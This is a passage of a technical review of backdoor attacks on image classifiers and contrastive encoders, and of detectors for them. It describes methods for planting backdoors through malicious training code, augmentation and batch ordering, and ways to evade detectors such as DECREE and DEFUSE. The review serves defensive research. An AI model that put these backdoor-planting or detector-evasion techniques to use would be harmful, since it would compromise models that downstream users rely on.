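$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1}\ \lVert \alpha_0\, g_m + \alpha_1\, g_b\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_0+\alpha_1 = 1,\ \ \alpha_0,\alpha_1 \ge 0$$

This picks the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

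For example, suppose a model has only two adjustable parameters, g_m is (3, 0) and g_b is (−1, 1). Equal weights give an average of (1, 0.5). A step against this average lowers the ordinary loss but raises the backdoor loss, because the average's dot product with g_b is −0.5. MGDA instead chooses weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, which give an average of (0.18, 0.71). The dot product of this average with either gradient is 0.53, so both losses fall at the same rate. The ordinary task, which has the larger gradient, gets the smaller weight, and the attacker didn't need to know either gradient beforehand.

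The argument for MGDA is stronger than the published evidence that it matters in practice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared it with fixed loss weights on a model that read images of two handwritten digits as a single number. One trigger made the model output the product of the digits, and another made it output their sum.

| Loss weights | Ordinary accuracy | Product backdoor | Sum backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
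| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed and equal | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| Chosen by MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

The improvement in ordinary accuracy is at least 3% according to the paper's text, but only 1.6 percentage points in its table. Training with equal weights, which a blind attacker could have written into the code without tuning, still planted both backdoors. The experiment tested one fixed setting on an easy task, so fixed weights might fail badly elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they do.

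### Results on ImageNet and the cost of the attack

In the main experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier from scratch on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. The trigger was a pattern of nine pixels and the target class was "hen". Clean accuracy was 65.3% with or without the attack, while the attack success rate rose from 0% to 99%.

They also ran the malicious code while fine-tuning an existing classifier with a clean accuracy of 69.1%. Clean accuracy stayed the same with the nine-pixel trigger and fell to 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger. It fell to 68.7% with a physical trigger, a toy Android figure, which the code represented during training as green and yellow rectangles. All three backdoors worked 99% of the time.

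Malicious code can also plant backdoors that do more than force one label. In another experiment, a model that counted faces in photographs switched to identifying four particular people when one pixel was turned off. It identified them with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for a clean model, and its accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. A backdoored model for judging film reviews rated 98% of reviews mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. His name is the trigger, so anyone who writes about him can activate the backdoor without an attacker tampering with the input.

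The ImageNet attack was not completely blind. When the model was trained from scratch, the attack code waited until the ordinary loss fell below 2. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could choose this threshold because the usual ImageNet training schedule is well known. For unfamiliar data, they propose watching the loss curve and attacking once it flattens. In their tests, this method correctly detected when the ImageNet and film-review models were close to convergence.

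The attack slows training and uses more memory. An ordinary training step has one forward pass, which calculates the loss, and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. The attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes to each batch where it runs. Memory use rises because each forward pass stores a record of its calculation. Reusing the loss weights from earlier batches removes the extra backward passes.

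An attacker can further reduce the extra time and memory by altering fewer batches. For the film-review model, one such version altered 10% of the batches and replaced half of the examples in each, or about 5% of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 90.4% and 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. Someone who knew exactly how long training should take might still notice the slowdown, but time and memory use vary so much with hardware and batch size that many users have no reliable baseline.

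### Augmentation routines that relabel or redraw images

Augmentation code is supposed to alter training images, so an altered image isn't suspicious in itself. Developers often take such code from open-source libraries without reading it. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three malicious routines that handle individual images and their labels but have no access to the model being trained.

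The simplest routine applies a genuine transform, such as a rotation by 45 degrees, to some of the images and changes their labels to the target class. The transform itself is the trigger. On CIFAR-10, most versions barely affected clean accuracy:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.43% | 10.08% |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 94.66% | 100.00% |
| Gaussian blur | 94.37% | 100.00% |
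| Inverted colours | 94.05% | 98.96% |
| Upside-down flip | 92.46% | 98.73% |
| CutMix with an image of the target class | 94.43% | 99.34% |

A developer who compared the labels before and after augmentation would catch most of these attacks. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, is harder to catch this way because the untampered version also changes labels. The CutMix attack was less effective on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it succeeded 81% to 84% of the time.

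Another routine avoids changing labels by using a generator, a neural network that produces new training images. Rance and colleagues trained the generator so that, given an image of a handwritten 1, it sometimes produced a 0 with the trigger on it. The new image kept the label 1, so the classifier learned to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1. Reviewing the code would not reveal the attack, because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's weights.

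This attack reduced clean accuracy so much that a developer would probably notice. In the best case on MNIST, it succeeded 99.65% of the time but lowered clean accuracy from 99.25% to 83.30%. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it reached 100% success only when clean accuracy had fallen from 84.14% to 26.21%. Rance and colleagues think the task may be too hard for the generator, which has to recognise the class of one image and then draw an image of a different class from scratch. The baseline classifiers seem to have used no generated images, so some of the drop may come from the generator's ordinary faults rather than the backdoor.

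### Steering training with natural images

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, went further by leaving every image and label unchanged. Their attack controls only which natural images the model receives and when. The malicious code could be in the training program's sampler, the operating system, the disk or the software that manages distributed storage.

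Order matters because each batch changes the model before the next one arrives. Let θ₁ be the model's parameters at the start of an epoch (one pass through the data), η the learning rate, and L_j the loss on batch j. After N batches, the parameters are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

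Batch order affects the double sum, which combines each batch with all the batches before it, but not the first sum. Random shuffling normally keeps the double sum from consistently pushing the model in a bad direction, but an attacker can choose an order that makes it do so.

The largest effect was on ordinary accuracy. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the code also moved images between batches, accuracy never exceeded 31%, and it reached that level only in the first epoch, while the code was still collecting the data it needed. After that, accuracy was barely above chance.

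Later work supports the basic effect but not always its size. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) explains theoretically why malicious reshuffling slows training and lowers accuracy. In a newer experiment, *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) found only a modest loss of accuracy over five epochs, and the models kept learning. The two experiments used different attacks and training lengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

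Lowering accuracy only requires disrupting the training. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to push the model in a particular direction, and Shumailov and colleagues do this by matching gradients. The code builds a batch of triggered images with the target label, calculates the gradient that training on it would produce, and then searches for a batch of natural images with nearly the same gradient:

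$$\min_{X_i}\ \left\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}_j,\theta_k) - \nabla_\theta L(X_i,\theta_k)\right\rVert^p \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_i \in X$$

Here X̂_j is the triggered batch, X_i is a batch of images from the real dataset X, θ_k is the current state of the model, and p sets how the formula measures the difference. The victim's model trains only on X_i. Because the optimizer receives only a gradient, it makes almost the same update as it would for the triggered batch.

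Finding the best natural batch is intractable, so Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 random ones and used the closest. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches. The backdoor attack repeats some images and leaves others out, so it needs control over which images the model receives as well as their order, although the paper's title mentions only ordering.

The backdoors were tested on CIFAR-10 with two levels of access to the victim's model. In the white-box tests, the malicious code could calculate gradients on the victim's model directly. In the black-box tests, it trained a stand-in model alongside the victim's and used the stand-in's gradients. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image, and the other was nine white lines across the top.

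| Trigger and access | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, white-box | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| White lines, white-box | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| White lines, black-box | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

Without an attack, about 10% of triggered images were classified as the target class. Training directly on triggered images raised this to more than 99%, so using natural images was a much weaker way to plant the same backdoor. The white lines hardly worked in the black-box tests. Results for the flag varied widely with the target class, with standard deviations between 13 and 23 percentage points.

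The black-box flag caused misclassification more reliably than it produced the attacker's chosen label. With batches of 64, 78% of triggered images got a wrong label, but only 49% were assigned to the target class. Clean accuracy stayed close to normal in all of these tests, so the attack might be enough for someone who only wants to make a classifier fail on images with a visible pattern.

### Matching gradients through augmentation

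Rance and colleagues' remaining routine combines this idea with AugMix, an augmentation method that applies several chains of simple transforms to an image and blends the results. AugMix normally sets the blend at random, but the malicious version sets it so that the batch produces nearly the same gradient as a triggered batch. Since the blend can vary continuously, the code can adjust it by gradient descent, which matches gradients more closely than picking the best of many random batches.

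The resulting images look like ordinary AugMix images and have correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 84.7% of the time with batches of 32 and 95.8% with batches of 128. Clean accuracy fell 4 to 5 points, from about 84% to about 79%. Larger batches probably help because each extra image gives the code more blending values to adjust.

Rance and colleagues report a 5.2% improvement over the ordering attack. This is apparently a relative figure, since their best result is 95.77% and the best ordering result is 91.03%, a difference of 4.74 percentage points. The ordering attack had the advantage of a white-box test, while the AugMix code used a stand-in model. But AugMix benefited from a stand-in with the same architecture as the victim's model, which an augmentation routine wouldn't ordinarily know. A stand-in with a different architecture would match the black-box ordering tests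 more closely.

The attack is also slow. Before each malicious batch, the code ran 200 rounds of optimisation, and it also had to keep training its own model. Rance and colleagues acknowledge that the delay is noticeable and that someone who read the source code carefully could discover the attack.

### What changes without labels

None of these attacks transfers directly to contrastive pre-training. In a supervised attack, the code can specify its target with a single number, such as the class index for "hen". An image-only contrastive dataset has no class labels, so the attack code needs a reference image or a feature vector to specify where in the feature space the encoder should place triggered images. *TrojanDec* (2025) describes encoder backdoors as making triggered inputs resemble a reference object chosen by the attacker.

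A blind attacker can't write a useful feature vector into the code in advance. The SimCLR loss depends only on the angles between feature vectors, so rotating them all together leaves it unchanged, and the vectors for hen images can point in completely different directions in two training runs. The code would instead have to include at least one reference image and pass it through the encoder throughout training to track its feature vector as the encoder changes. This might help a reviewer spot the attack, since code that calculates a loss has no obvious reason to contain an image.

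Without using a reference image, the malicious code could train the encoder to map triggered images to a point the attacker chose in embedding space, but a downstream classifier might then give those images any label. If the attacker does use a reference image, the victim's classifier might still misclassify it, as happened with BadEncoder.

Captions remove much of this difficulty. Code that alters CLIP's training could pair triggered images with a sentence naming the target class, as a data contributor can, and the text encoder would then supply the feature vector.

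BadEncoder preserves ordinary performance by comparing the altered encoder with a clean copy. A blind attacker has no clean copy because the encoder doesn't exist yet, so the ordinary contrastive loss would have to preserve performance instead. MGDA could weight this loss against a backdoor loss as it does in supervised training, since it needs only gradients.

Choosing when to start would be harder. SimCLR's loss depends on the batch size and the temperature, so a threshold such as "loss below 2" means little. An encoder that can't tell any views apart has a loss of about 1.10 with two images in a batch, as in the earlier example, but about 9.01 with 4,096.

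Augmentation code has more influence over contrastive training than over supervised training. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) calls augmentation indispensable to contrastive methods, whereas supervised methods can work without it. Malicious code can replace one of the two views with a different image. This creates a false positive pair, as in Chen and colleagues' oracle poisoning, without changing a label or matching a gradient.

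Malicious augmentation code could also add the trigger after cropping and blurring, so the victim's use of blur would not make the attack fail as it does with CTRL. However, some of the triggers in *Augmentation Backdoors*, such as blur, would be poor choices. SimCLR already trains the encoder to give blurred and unblurred views of an image similar vectors, and a backdoor triggered by blur would work against that training.

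The effects of a malicious sampler are harder to predict. In methods that use other images in the batch as negatives, such as SimCLR, the sampler controls what each image is pushed away from. That gives an attacker more influence, but it also complicates gradient matching, because swapping one image changes the loss for every other image in the batch. In supervised training, the batch gradient is roughly an average over separate images. Nobody seems to have tested whether natural images can imitate the gradient of a false pair under SimCLR's conditions.

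### The state of the evidence for contrastive learning

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration of a code-only attack on contrastive pre-training, but the literature searches behind this statement were not exhaustive and may have missed one.

Recent attacks on contrastive encoders usually assume much more access. The attacker in *DSBA* (2026) is a model provider who controls the architecture and all of pre-training. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on image-text encoders, assumes complete control over CLIP's training, including the data and the model's parameters. Either attacker could presumably also alter the training code, but the experiments don't show what an attacker could achieve by changing only the code.

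Kuniyilh and Machacy's survey lists augmentation, the construction of positive pairs and the choice of negatives among the places where an attacker could interfere, but its tables of published techniques contain no attack that works only by changing code. *TrojanDec* divides attacks on encoders into those that poison the pre-training dataset and those that alter the parameters of a finished encoder, which leaves no category for malicious training code.

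Researchers have continued to study code-only attacks for other purposes. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses altered training code to make a model leak which examples it was trained on. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) hides an attack in the code that defines a language model. The attack searches for passwords and similar secrets during fine-tuning, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the weights or know the secrets in advance.

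The closest evidence for contrastive learning is oracle poisoning, which can also leave the stored dataset clean. Chen and colleagues ran the attack themselves, on a known dataset with settings they could check. Their results show that the false pairs work, but not that a blind attacker could set them up. There is no obvious technical barrier to doing so, but the attacker would mainly have to guess a suitable reference image and number of false pairs, and it is unknown how often a wrong guess would ruin the attack.

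### Poisoned batches and poisoned datasets

Training code that creates triggered examples can have the same effect as data poisoning. If an augmentation routine that relabels examples produces the same batches as a poisoned dataset, it also produces the same gradients and the same model. The difference is that the code creates the malicious examples in memory, while a poisoned dataset already contains them.

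| Attack | Stored dataset | Batch after augmentation | Loss calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poisoned images | Poisoned images | Poisoned images |
| Relabelling augmentation | Clean | Transformed images with false labels | The same images and labels |
| AugMix attack | Clean | Plausible images with correct labels, blended to match a gradient | The same images |
| Batch-order attack | Clean | Natural images in an unusual selection | The same images |
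| Altered loss | Clean | Clean | Triggered copies added |

An audit of the stored dataset can find only data poisoning. Recording the batches after augmentation would also expose the false labels, but not the altered loss, which creates its triggered copies later. In the AugMix and batch-order attacks, no single training image needs to look wrong. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing the structure of the loss calculation with a trusted copy.

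Developers may not be checking the sampler much either. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched public code on GitHub and found 290 files, 2.6% of the total, that group images into batches before shuffling instead of after. These are probably mistakes or deliberate shortcuts, but they suggest that an unusual sampling order can remain in public code without anyone objecting.

Malicious code also has an advantage over poisoned data because it can add triggered examples to every batch. Some defences limit the influence of unusual gradients, on the assumption that poisoned examples are rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested one such defence at a strength that stopped an attack with 1% of the dataset poisoned, but their code attack still succeeded 99% of the time. They also added loss terms that train the model to look normal to two other kinds of defence. With these terms, the backdoors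 still worked more than 99% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

A victim of data poisoning can remove the bad images and retrain with the same code, but after a code attack, retraining with the same code will plant the backdoor again, even on a new dataset. This also affects defences that train a clean model for comparison, because that model will have the backdoor too if the defender trains it with the infected code.

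Some cases are hard to classify as either data poisoning or malicious training code. A malicious script that prepares images and saves them to disk before training is code, but it leaves a poisoned dataset that an audit could find. A compromised disk might return the wrong images during training and the right ones during an audit. In Rance and colleagues' generator attack, the dataset and source code are both clean. The backdoor comes from a file of weights that the developer may regard as neither data nor code, so a laboratory that checks its images and reviews its code could still miss it.

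## Detecting a backdoor from the encoder alone

Most people who build on a published encoder never see its training data or code, so they have no dataset to filter. They have the weights, or only an interface that takes an image and returns a feature vector. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two older detectors for classifiers, largely failed against BadEncoder. These users can still test the encoder before relying on it, or check each incoming image while the encoder is in use.

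### Searching for a small trigger

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-Trained Encoders* (CVPR 2023) introduced DECREE, a detector that tests the encoder. BadEncoder pulls every triggered image towards the same reference image, which also brings the triggered images close to one another. DECREE relies on this side effect. Among 1,024 random CIFAR10 images, the average cosine similarity between two feature vectors was 0.22 in a clean encoder and 0.24 in a backdoored one. Pasting the trigger onto the images raised it to 0.29 in the clean encoder and 0.99 in the backdoored one.

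The user doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE has to search for one. It starts with a random pattern t and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Stamping the pattern onto an image x gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

Gradient descent then adjusts m and t to solve

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

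where f is the encoder and N the number of images in a batch. The solution is the smallest pattern that gives a batch of unrelated images almost the same feature vector. (The paper's own formula defines the mask the other way round, with 1 keeping the original pixel. Taken literally, shrinking that mask would enlarge the trigger.)

A pattern that covers the whole picture would make any encoder's feature vectors alike, so DECREE measures how small the pattern can get. It divides the smallest pattern's size by the largest size an input could have, and reports a backdoor if the ratio is below 0.1. In one pair of encoders trained on CIFAR10, the ratio was 0.154 for the clean encoder and 0.047 for the backdoored one. The pattern can differ from the attacker's trigger as long as it moves images into the same crowded part of the feature space.

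DECREE's search needs no labels and no guess about the target class. This is an advantage over scanning a downstream classifier, which can reveal the backdoor only if the classifier's task includes the attacker's target. However, DECREE in this form runs gradient descent through the encoder, so the user needs the weights, not just an interface that accepts images.

### DECREE's results on 444 encoders

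DECREE was tested on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. BadEncoder produced most of the backdoors, and Carlini and Terzis's captioned-image attack produced the rest.

| Encoders | Kind of attack | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only, BadEncoder | Process compromise | 261 | 261 |
| CLIP, BadEncoder | Process compromise | 36 | 36 |
| CLIP, Carlini and Terzis | Data poisoning | 36 | 33 |
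| Clean | None | 111 | 2 |

The three encoders that DECREE missed had all learned the backdoor from captions. Because that attack uses many captions for one class, the triggered images have several targets instead of one, and their embeddings cluster less tightly.

These results come from strong backdoors, since the evaluation included a BadEncoder encoder only if its attack success rate was at least 99%. In tests on other data-poisoning attacks, DECREE detected CorruptEncoder but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, whose ratios were both around 0.23. The SSL-Backdoor encoder had an attack success rate below 10%, so there was little backdoor behavior to detect. DECREE searches for a small patch, which makes it poorly suited to CTRL, whose faint pattern covers the whole image.

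A false-alarm rate of 2 in 111 is low for a single check but high for someone who screens many encoders. If one published encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor, a user who scanned all 1,000 would get about 18 false alarms along with the real one. But a scan takes only 15 to 20 seconds, so a slower second check on the flagged encoders would be practical. Older scanners took 2 to 10 minutes and needed a downstream classifier that took more than an hour to train. DECREE also works without the pre-training data. It used images from STL10 to separate clean from backdoored encoders trained on CIFAR10.

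DECREE's developers also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and adds a term to BadEncoder's loss that pushes triggered images away from one another. This raised the ratio to 0.14, high enough to avoid an alarm, but lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%. They conclude that an attacker can't easily have both stealth and a high success rate. But a backdoor that works about 70% of the time is still dangerous, and this was a simple way to spread the images out, so a better one might lower the success rate less.

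### DRUPE and the position of triggered images

Five of the nine researchers behind DECREE also worked on DRUPE, an attack published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues first measured what makes BadEncoder detectable. Triggered images had an average similarity of 0.99 to each other, compared with 0.27 for clean images. Triggered images also lay well outside the region that clean images occupy. The Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another, was 0.107 between clean and triggered images, about 14 times the distance between two random samples of clean images.

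Beatrix, a detector that looks for anomalies in feature vectors, used these signs to catch triggered images from earlier attacks with more than 90% accuracy. DRUPE fine-tunes a clean encoder as BadEncoder does, but has further goals:

- The triggered images' features should follow a distribution close to that of clean images.
- The clean images' features should stay as tightly grouped as before, so that the two distributions don't become similar through damage to the clean one.
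- The triggered images should spread out over a region about as wide as the target class normally occupies.

The last goal helps explain how DRUPE avoids the trade-off reported in the DECREE paper. A triggered image can lie anywhere in the region that a downstream classifier assigns to the target class, and it doesn't have to coincide with the reference image. DRUPE spreads triggered images out within that region, whereas the attack tested in the DECREE paper pushed them apart without regard to where they went, which probably moved many of them outside the region.

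Tao and colleagues report that DRUPE made the distributional difference ten times smaller than earlier attacks did, and the similarity among triggered images three times smaller, with comparable clean accuracy and attack success. They also report that it evaded both DECREE and Beatrix. Their result shows that a backdoor can work without leaving a tight, isolated cluster, which removes the main reason for trusting a scan that finds no backdoor. For some models, researchers have proved that a backdoor can be built so that no efficient test can find it.

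DRUPE needs no more access than BadEncoder, so a republisher can use it. A data contributor can't add objectives like DRUPE's to the victim's loss function and would have to approximate them with images. Compromising the training process therefore gives an attacker more control over how a backdoor appears to a detector. However, DECREE also fails on SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which only poison the data.

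### Invisible and input-specific triggers

DECREE's threat model also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern that works on every image. Its developers tested two triggers from supervised learning that break this assumption. One warps the whole image, and the other varies with each input. With BadEncoder's training procedure, each succeeded only about 10% of the time on STL10, which is no better than chance. They concluded that such attacks could hardly succeed in self-supervised learning.

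Later attacks succeeded with faint triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* observes that such triggers resemble the changes made by augmentation, so the encoder learns to ignore them. Its attack, INACTIVE, optimises a trigger that people can't see but that differs from ordinary augmentation. DSBA, from 2026, varies the trigger with the input. Both attacks require control over how the encoder learns.

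Neither kind of trigger is the small, fixed patch that DECREE was designed to find. DECREE might still detect these attacks, because it doesn't need to recover the real trigger. If an input-specific attack still gives its triggered images tightly clustered embeddings, some small patch might push other images into the same cluster. A user can't count on this, and an attacker who combined an invisible trigger with DRUPE's wider spread of embeddings would make the backdoor even harder to detect.

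### DEFUSE: redrawing an image from its features

DEFUSE and the Platonic defence, both from 2026, check individual images instead of the encoder. They need only feature vectors, so they also suit a customer who can only query the encoder through an interface. Both come from the group that developed Noisy Alignment.

The idea behind DEFUSE is that a feature vector should describe the image it came from. Chen and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step, to turn feature vectors back into pictures. The method works as follows:

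1. The user passes a large collection of ordinary images through the suspect encoder and saves the feature vectors.
2. The user fine-tunes part of a public diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL, to generate each image from its feature vector.
3. When a new image arrives, the suspect encoder computes its feature vector, and the diffusion model draws a picture from that vector alone.
4. A trusted encoder, DINOv2, compares the new image with the drawn one. If the two are too dissimilar, DEFUSE flags the image.

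With G for the diffusion model and φ for the trusted encoder, the score is

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

In some of the experiments, the attacker's target was a banana. The backdoored encoder maps a panda photograph containing the trigger to a feature vector like a banana's, so the diffusion model generates a banana or a meaningless image. DINOv2 gives the photograph and the generated image very different vectors, so the score is low.

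Comparing what the images show works much better than comparing their pixels, because a feature vector retains little about layout. Even a good drawing of a panda made from the vector may put the panda in a different place. For BadEncoder, comparing pixels gave an AUROC of 0.69, while comparing with DINOv2 gave 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

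DeDe, an older detector, also reconstructs images but gives its decoder some of the original pixels. The decoder can then reproduce the original regardless of what the feature vector contains. In a test on small traffic-sign images, shrinking the trigger lowered DeDe's AUROC to 0.82 while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. DEFUSE avoids this problem by withholding the original from the generator.

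### Detection and false alarms

Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE on seven attacks, including BadCLIP, which attacks CLIP using optimised noise as the trigger. The table gives recall (the share of triggered images that DEFUSE flagged), precision (the share of flagged images that were triggered) and AUPRC, which summarises the two across all possible alarm thresholds. The false-alarm rates are calculated from recall and precision, assuming that the tests used equal numbers of triggered and clean images. The failing detectors' precision in the same tests was close to 50%, which suggests that they did.

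| Attack | Recall | Precision | AUPRC | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data poisoning* | | | | |
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 81.0% | 0.81 | 20% |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | 0.84 | 23% |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% | 0.88 | 20% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 98.0% | 92.3% | 0.96 | 8% |
| *Process compromise* | | | | |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | 0.89 | 17% |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 84.7% | 0.81 | 14% |
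| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | 0.90 | 19% |

DEFUSE's average AUPRC is 0.87 for both kinds of attack. It tests whether the feature vector matches the image, so it makes little difference whether the mismatch came from poisoned data or altered weights. DRUPE makes the features of triggered images look normal, which had some effect but didn't defeat DEFUSE, because a picture of a panda doesn't match banana features even when those features are typical of ordinary bananas.

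The false alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images carry BadEncoder's trigger. At the rates above, DEFUSE would flag about 9 of them, along with roughly 170 clean images, so a system that automatically rejected every flagged image would lose about a sixth of its clean ones. Chen and colleagues found that DINOv2's similarity score is lower for crowded scenes, images with several objects and images containing text, so false alarms would probably be more common for these images. On specialised images, false-alarm rates ranged from 2% for one set of aerial photographs to 17% for chest X-rays, although the diffusion model was trained on ordinary photographs.

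In another test, only 1% of the images carried the trigger and each detector could remove at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE found 92.6% of the triggered images for the Carlini and Terzis attack and 73.4% for BadCLIP, but only 43.8% for SSL-Backdoor and 39.4% for BadEncoder. Training an additional classifier to recognise the poisoned images raised all four figures to at least 99.8%. This step requires 10,000 images known to be clean.

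Setting the detection threshold is also difficult, because the user has no triggered images to calibrate it with. Chen and colleagues found that the best threshold rises roughly in line with how well the diffusion model reconstructs ordinary images, which the user can measure. This relationship explains about two-thirds of the variation in the best threshold, so the estimate could still be well off for a particular encoder.

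### Adaptive attacks on DEFUSE and its cost

An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add a small, optimised disturbance to a triggered image so that the drawn picture matches it better. In a test on 50 images, this lowered the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the disturbed images before checking them raised it back to 0.90. This is encouraging against an attacker who doesn't expect the noise, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing a disturbance also optimised to survive it.

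They also added up to 30,000 triggered images, about 3.3% of the total, to the images used to fine-tune the diffusion model. Detection hardly changed, so the user's own images don't have to be perfectly clean.

Both tests leave the encoder unchanged. An operator or a republisher can instead train the encoder against a known detector, as in DECREE's adaptive test. To evade DEFUSE, the encoder would have to produce a feature vector that leads a classifier to the target label while the diffusion model still reproduces the original image. These goals conflict, but perhaps not completely, because a classifier and a diffusion model may rely on different parts of the vector. Until this is tested, DEFUSE's good results on DRUPE show only how it performs against an attack designed to evade other detectors.

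DEFUSE requires much more computation than DECREE. The user has to send around a million images through the suspect encoder, which could be costly with a paid interface, and then fine-tune a large diffusion model on the results. Every encoder has its own feature space, so a new encoder requires a new fine-tuning run. After that, each check requires generating a picture, which needs about 20 denoising steps, and running DINOv2 twice. Chen and colleagues report step counts but no running times.

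### The Platonic defence: agreement between encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors by comparing encoders directly. Its name comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. Chen, Dong and colleagues compared eight models and found that trained models tended to place the same images close together, while untrained copies of the same networks showed almost no such overlap. If separately trained encoders normally represent an image in similar ways, a mismatch suggests that someone has tampered with one of them.

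Since two encoders may use different directions for the same object, Chen and colleagues train a network to translate between their feature vectors. It takes the suspect encoder's vector and the vectors that K trusted reference encoders give for the same image, and converts them into new vectors h_s and h_1 to h_K. From these it calculates an energy E, which is low when the encoders agree:

$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

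The numbers α and β are also learned. Training uses matched examples, in which all the vectors come from one image, and mismatched examples, in which some come from different images. The network learns to give the matched examples low energy and the mismatched ones high energy. Training requires no triggered images, labels or knowledge of the attack.

At test time, the suspect encoder might give a photograph of a dog with the trigger a truck's feature vector, while the references still give it a dog's. Such a combination would have appeared in training only among the mismatched examples, so its energy should be high. The main experiments used two references, DINOv2 and the image encoder from SigLIP2, a system trained on images and captions.

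The average AUROC was 0.94 across seven attacks on an image-only encoder, ranging from 0.84 to 1.00, and about 0.95 across two attacks on CLIP. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, so we can't tell from these figures how many clean images a user would lose.

Five of the seven attacks on the image-only encoder are normally carried out by data poisoning, but the experiments don't compare data poisoning with process compromise, because Chen and colleagues implanted every backdoor by further training a finished encoder. For the image-only encoder, they also added a loss term that preserved its ordinary features, which someone who only contributes data couldn't do. The results show how well the defence handles different triggers planted in the same way.

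Detection takes fairly little compute. It needs one pass through each reference encoder and one through a 12-layer network, which Chen and colleagues trained for five epochs on part of ImageNet. It doesn't generate any images.

### When the references are not clean

Both defences assume that the attacker hasn't compromised the trusted models. Chen and colleagues tested this for the Platonic defence with four reference models, adding AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two. They measured the attack success rate after the defence corrected the suspect feature vectors.

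| Compromised references | Remaining attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| One, not SigLIP2 | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 25.7% |
| Two, not including SigLIP2 | 0.0% to 0.5% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 46.2% to 78.2% |
| The three others, but not SigLIP2 | 3.9% |
| All four | 100.0% |

The defence still worked when three of the four references were compromised, as long as SigLIP2 was clean, but it became much weaker when SigLIP2 alone was compromised. Chen and colleagues suggest that the defence can also tolerate two compromised references if the pair is varied enough, but the attack success rate was at least 46% for every compromised pair that included SigLIP2. Having four references therefore gave much less protection than one might expect.

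The two kinds of attacker threaten this assumption differently. A republisher has altered one file, so the references stay clean if the user gets them from their original publishers. A user who downloads every encoder from the same unofficial collection loses that protection. A data contributor doesn't need access to any laboratory, because web crawls overlap and poisoned images posted online could enter the training data of both the suspect encoder and its references. The encoders might then agree about a triggered image because they all learned the same backdoor. This would require an attack that works across different training methods and very large datasets, and neither paper tests for one.

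A user who has trustworthy reference encoders may not need the suspect one. For ordinary photographs, they could build the classifier on DINOv2 instead. The defences make more sense when the suspect encoder does something the references can't, or when replacing it would mean rebuilding an existing system. But if the suspect encoder is better on unusual images, the references may represent those images poorly, and its disagreement with them is then weaker evidence of an attack.

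### What the energy-gap proposition covers

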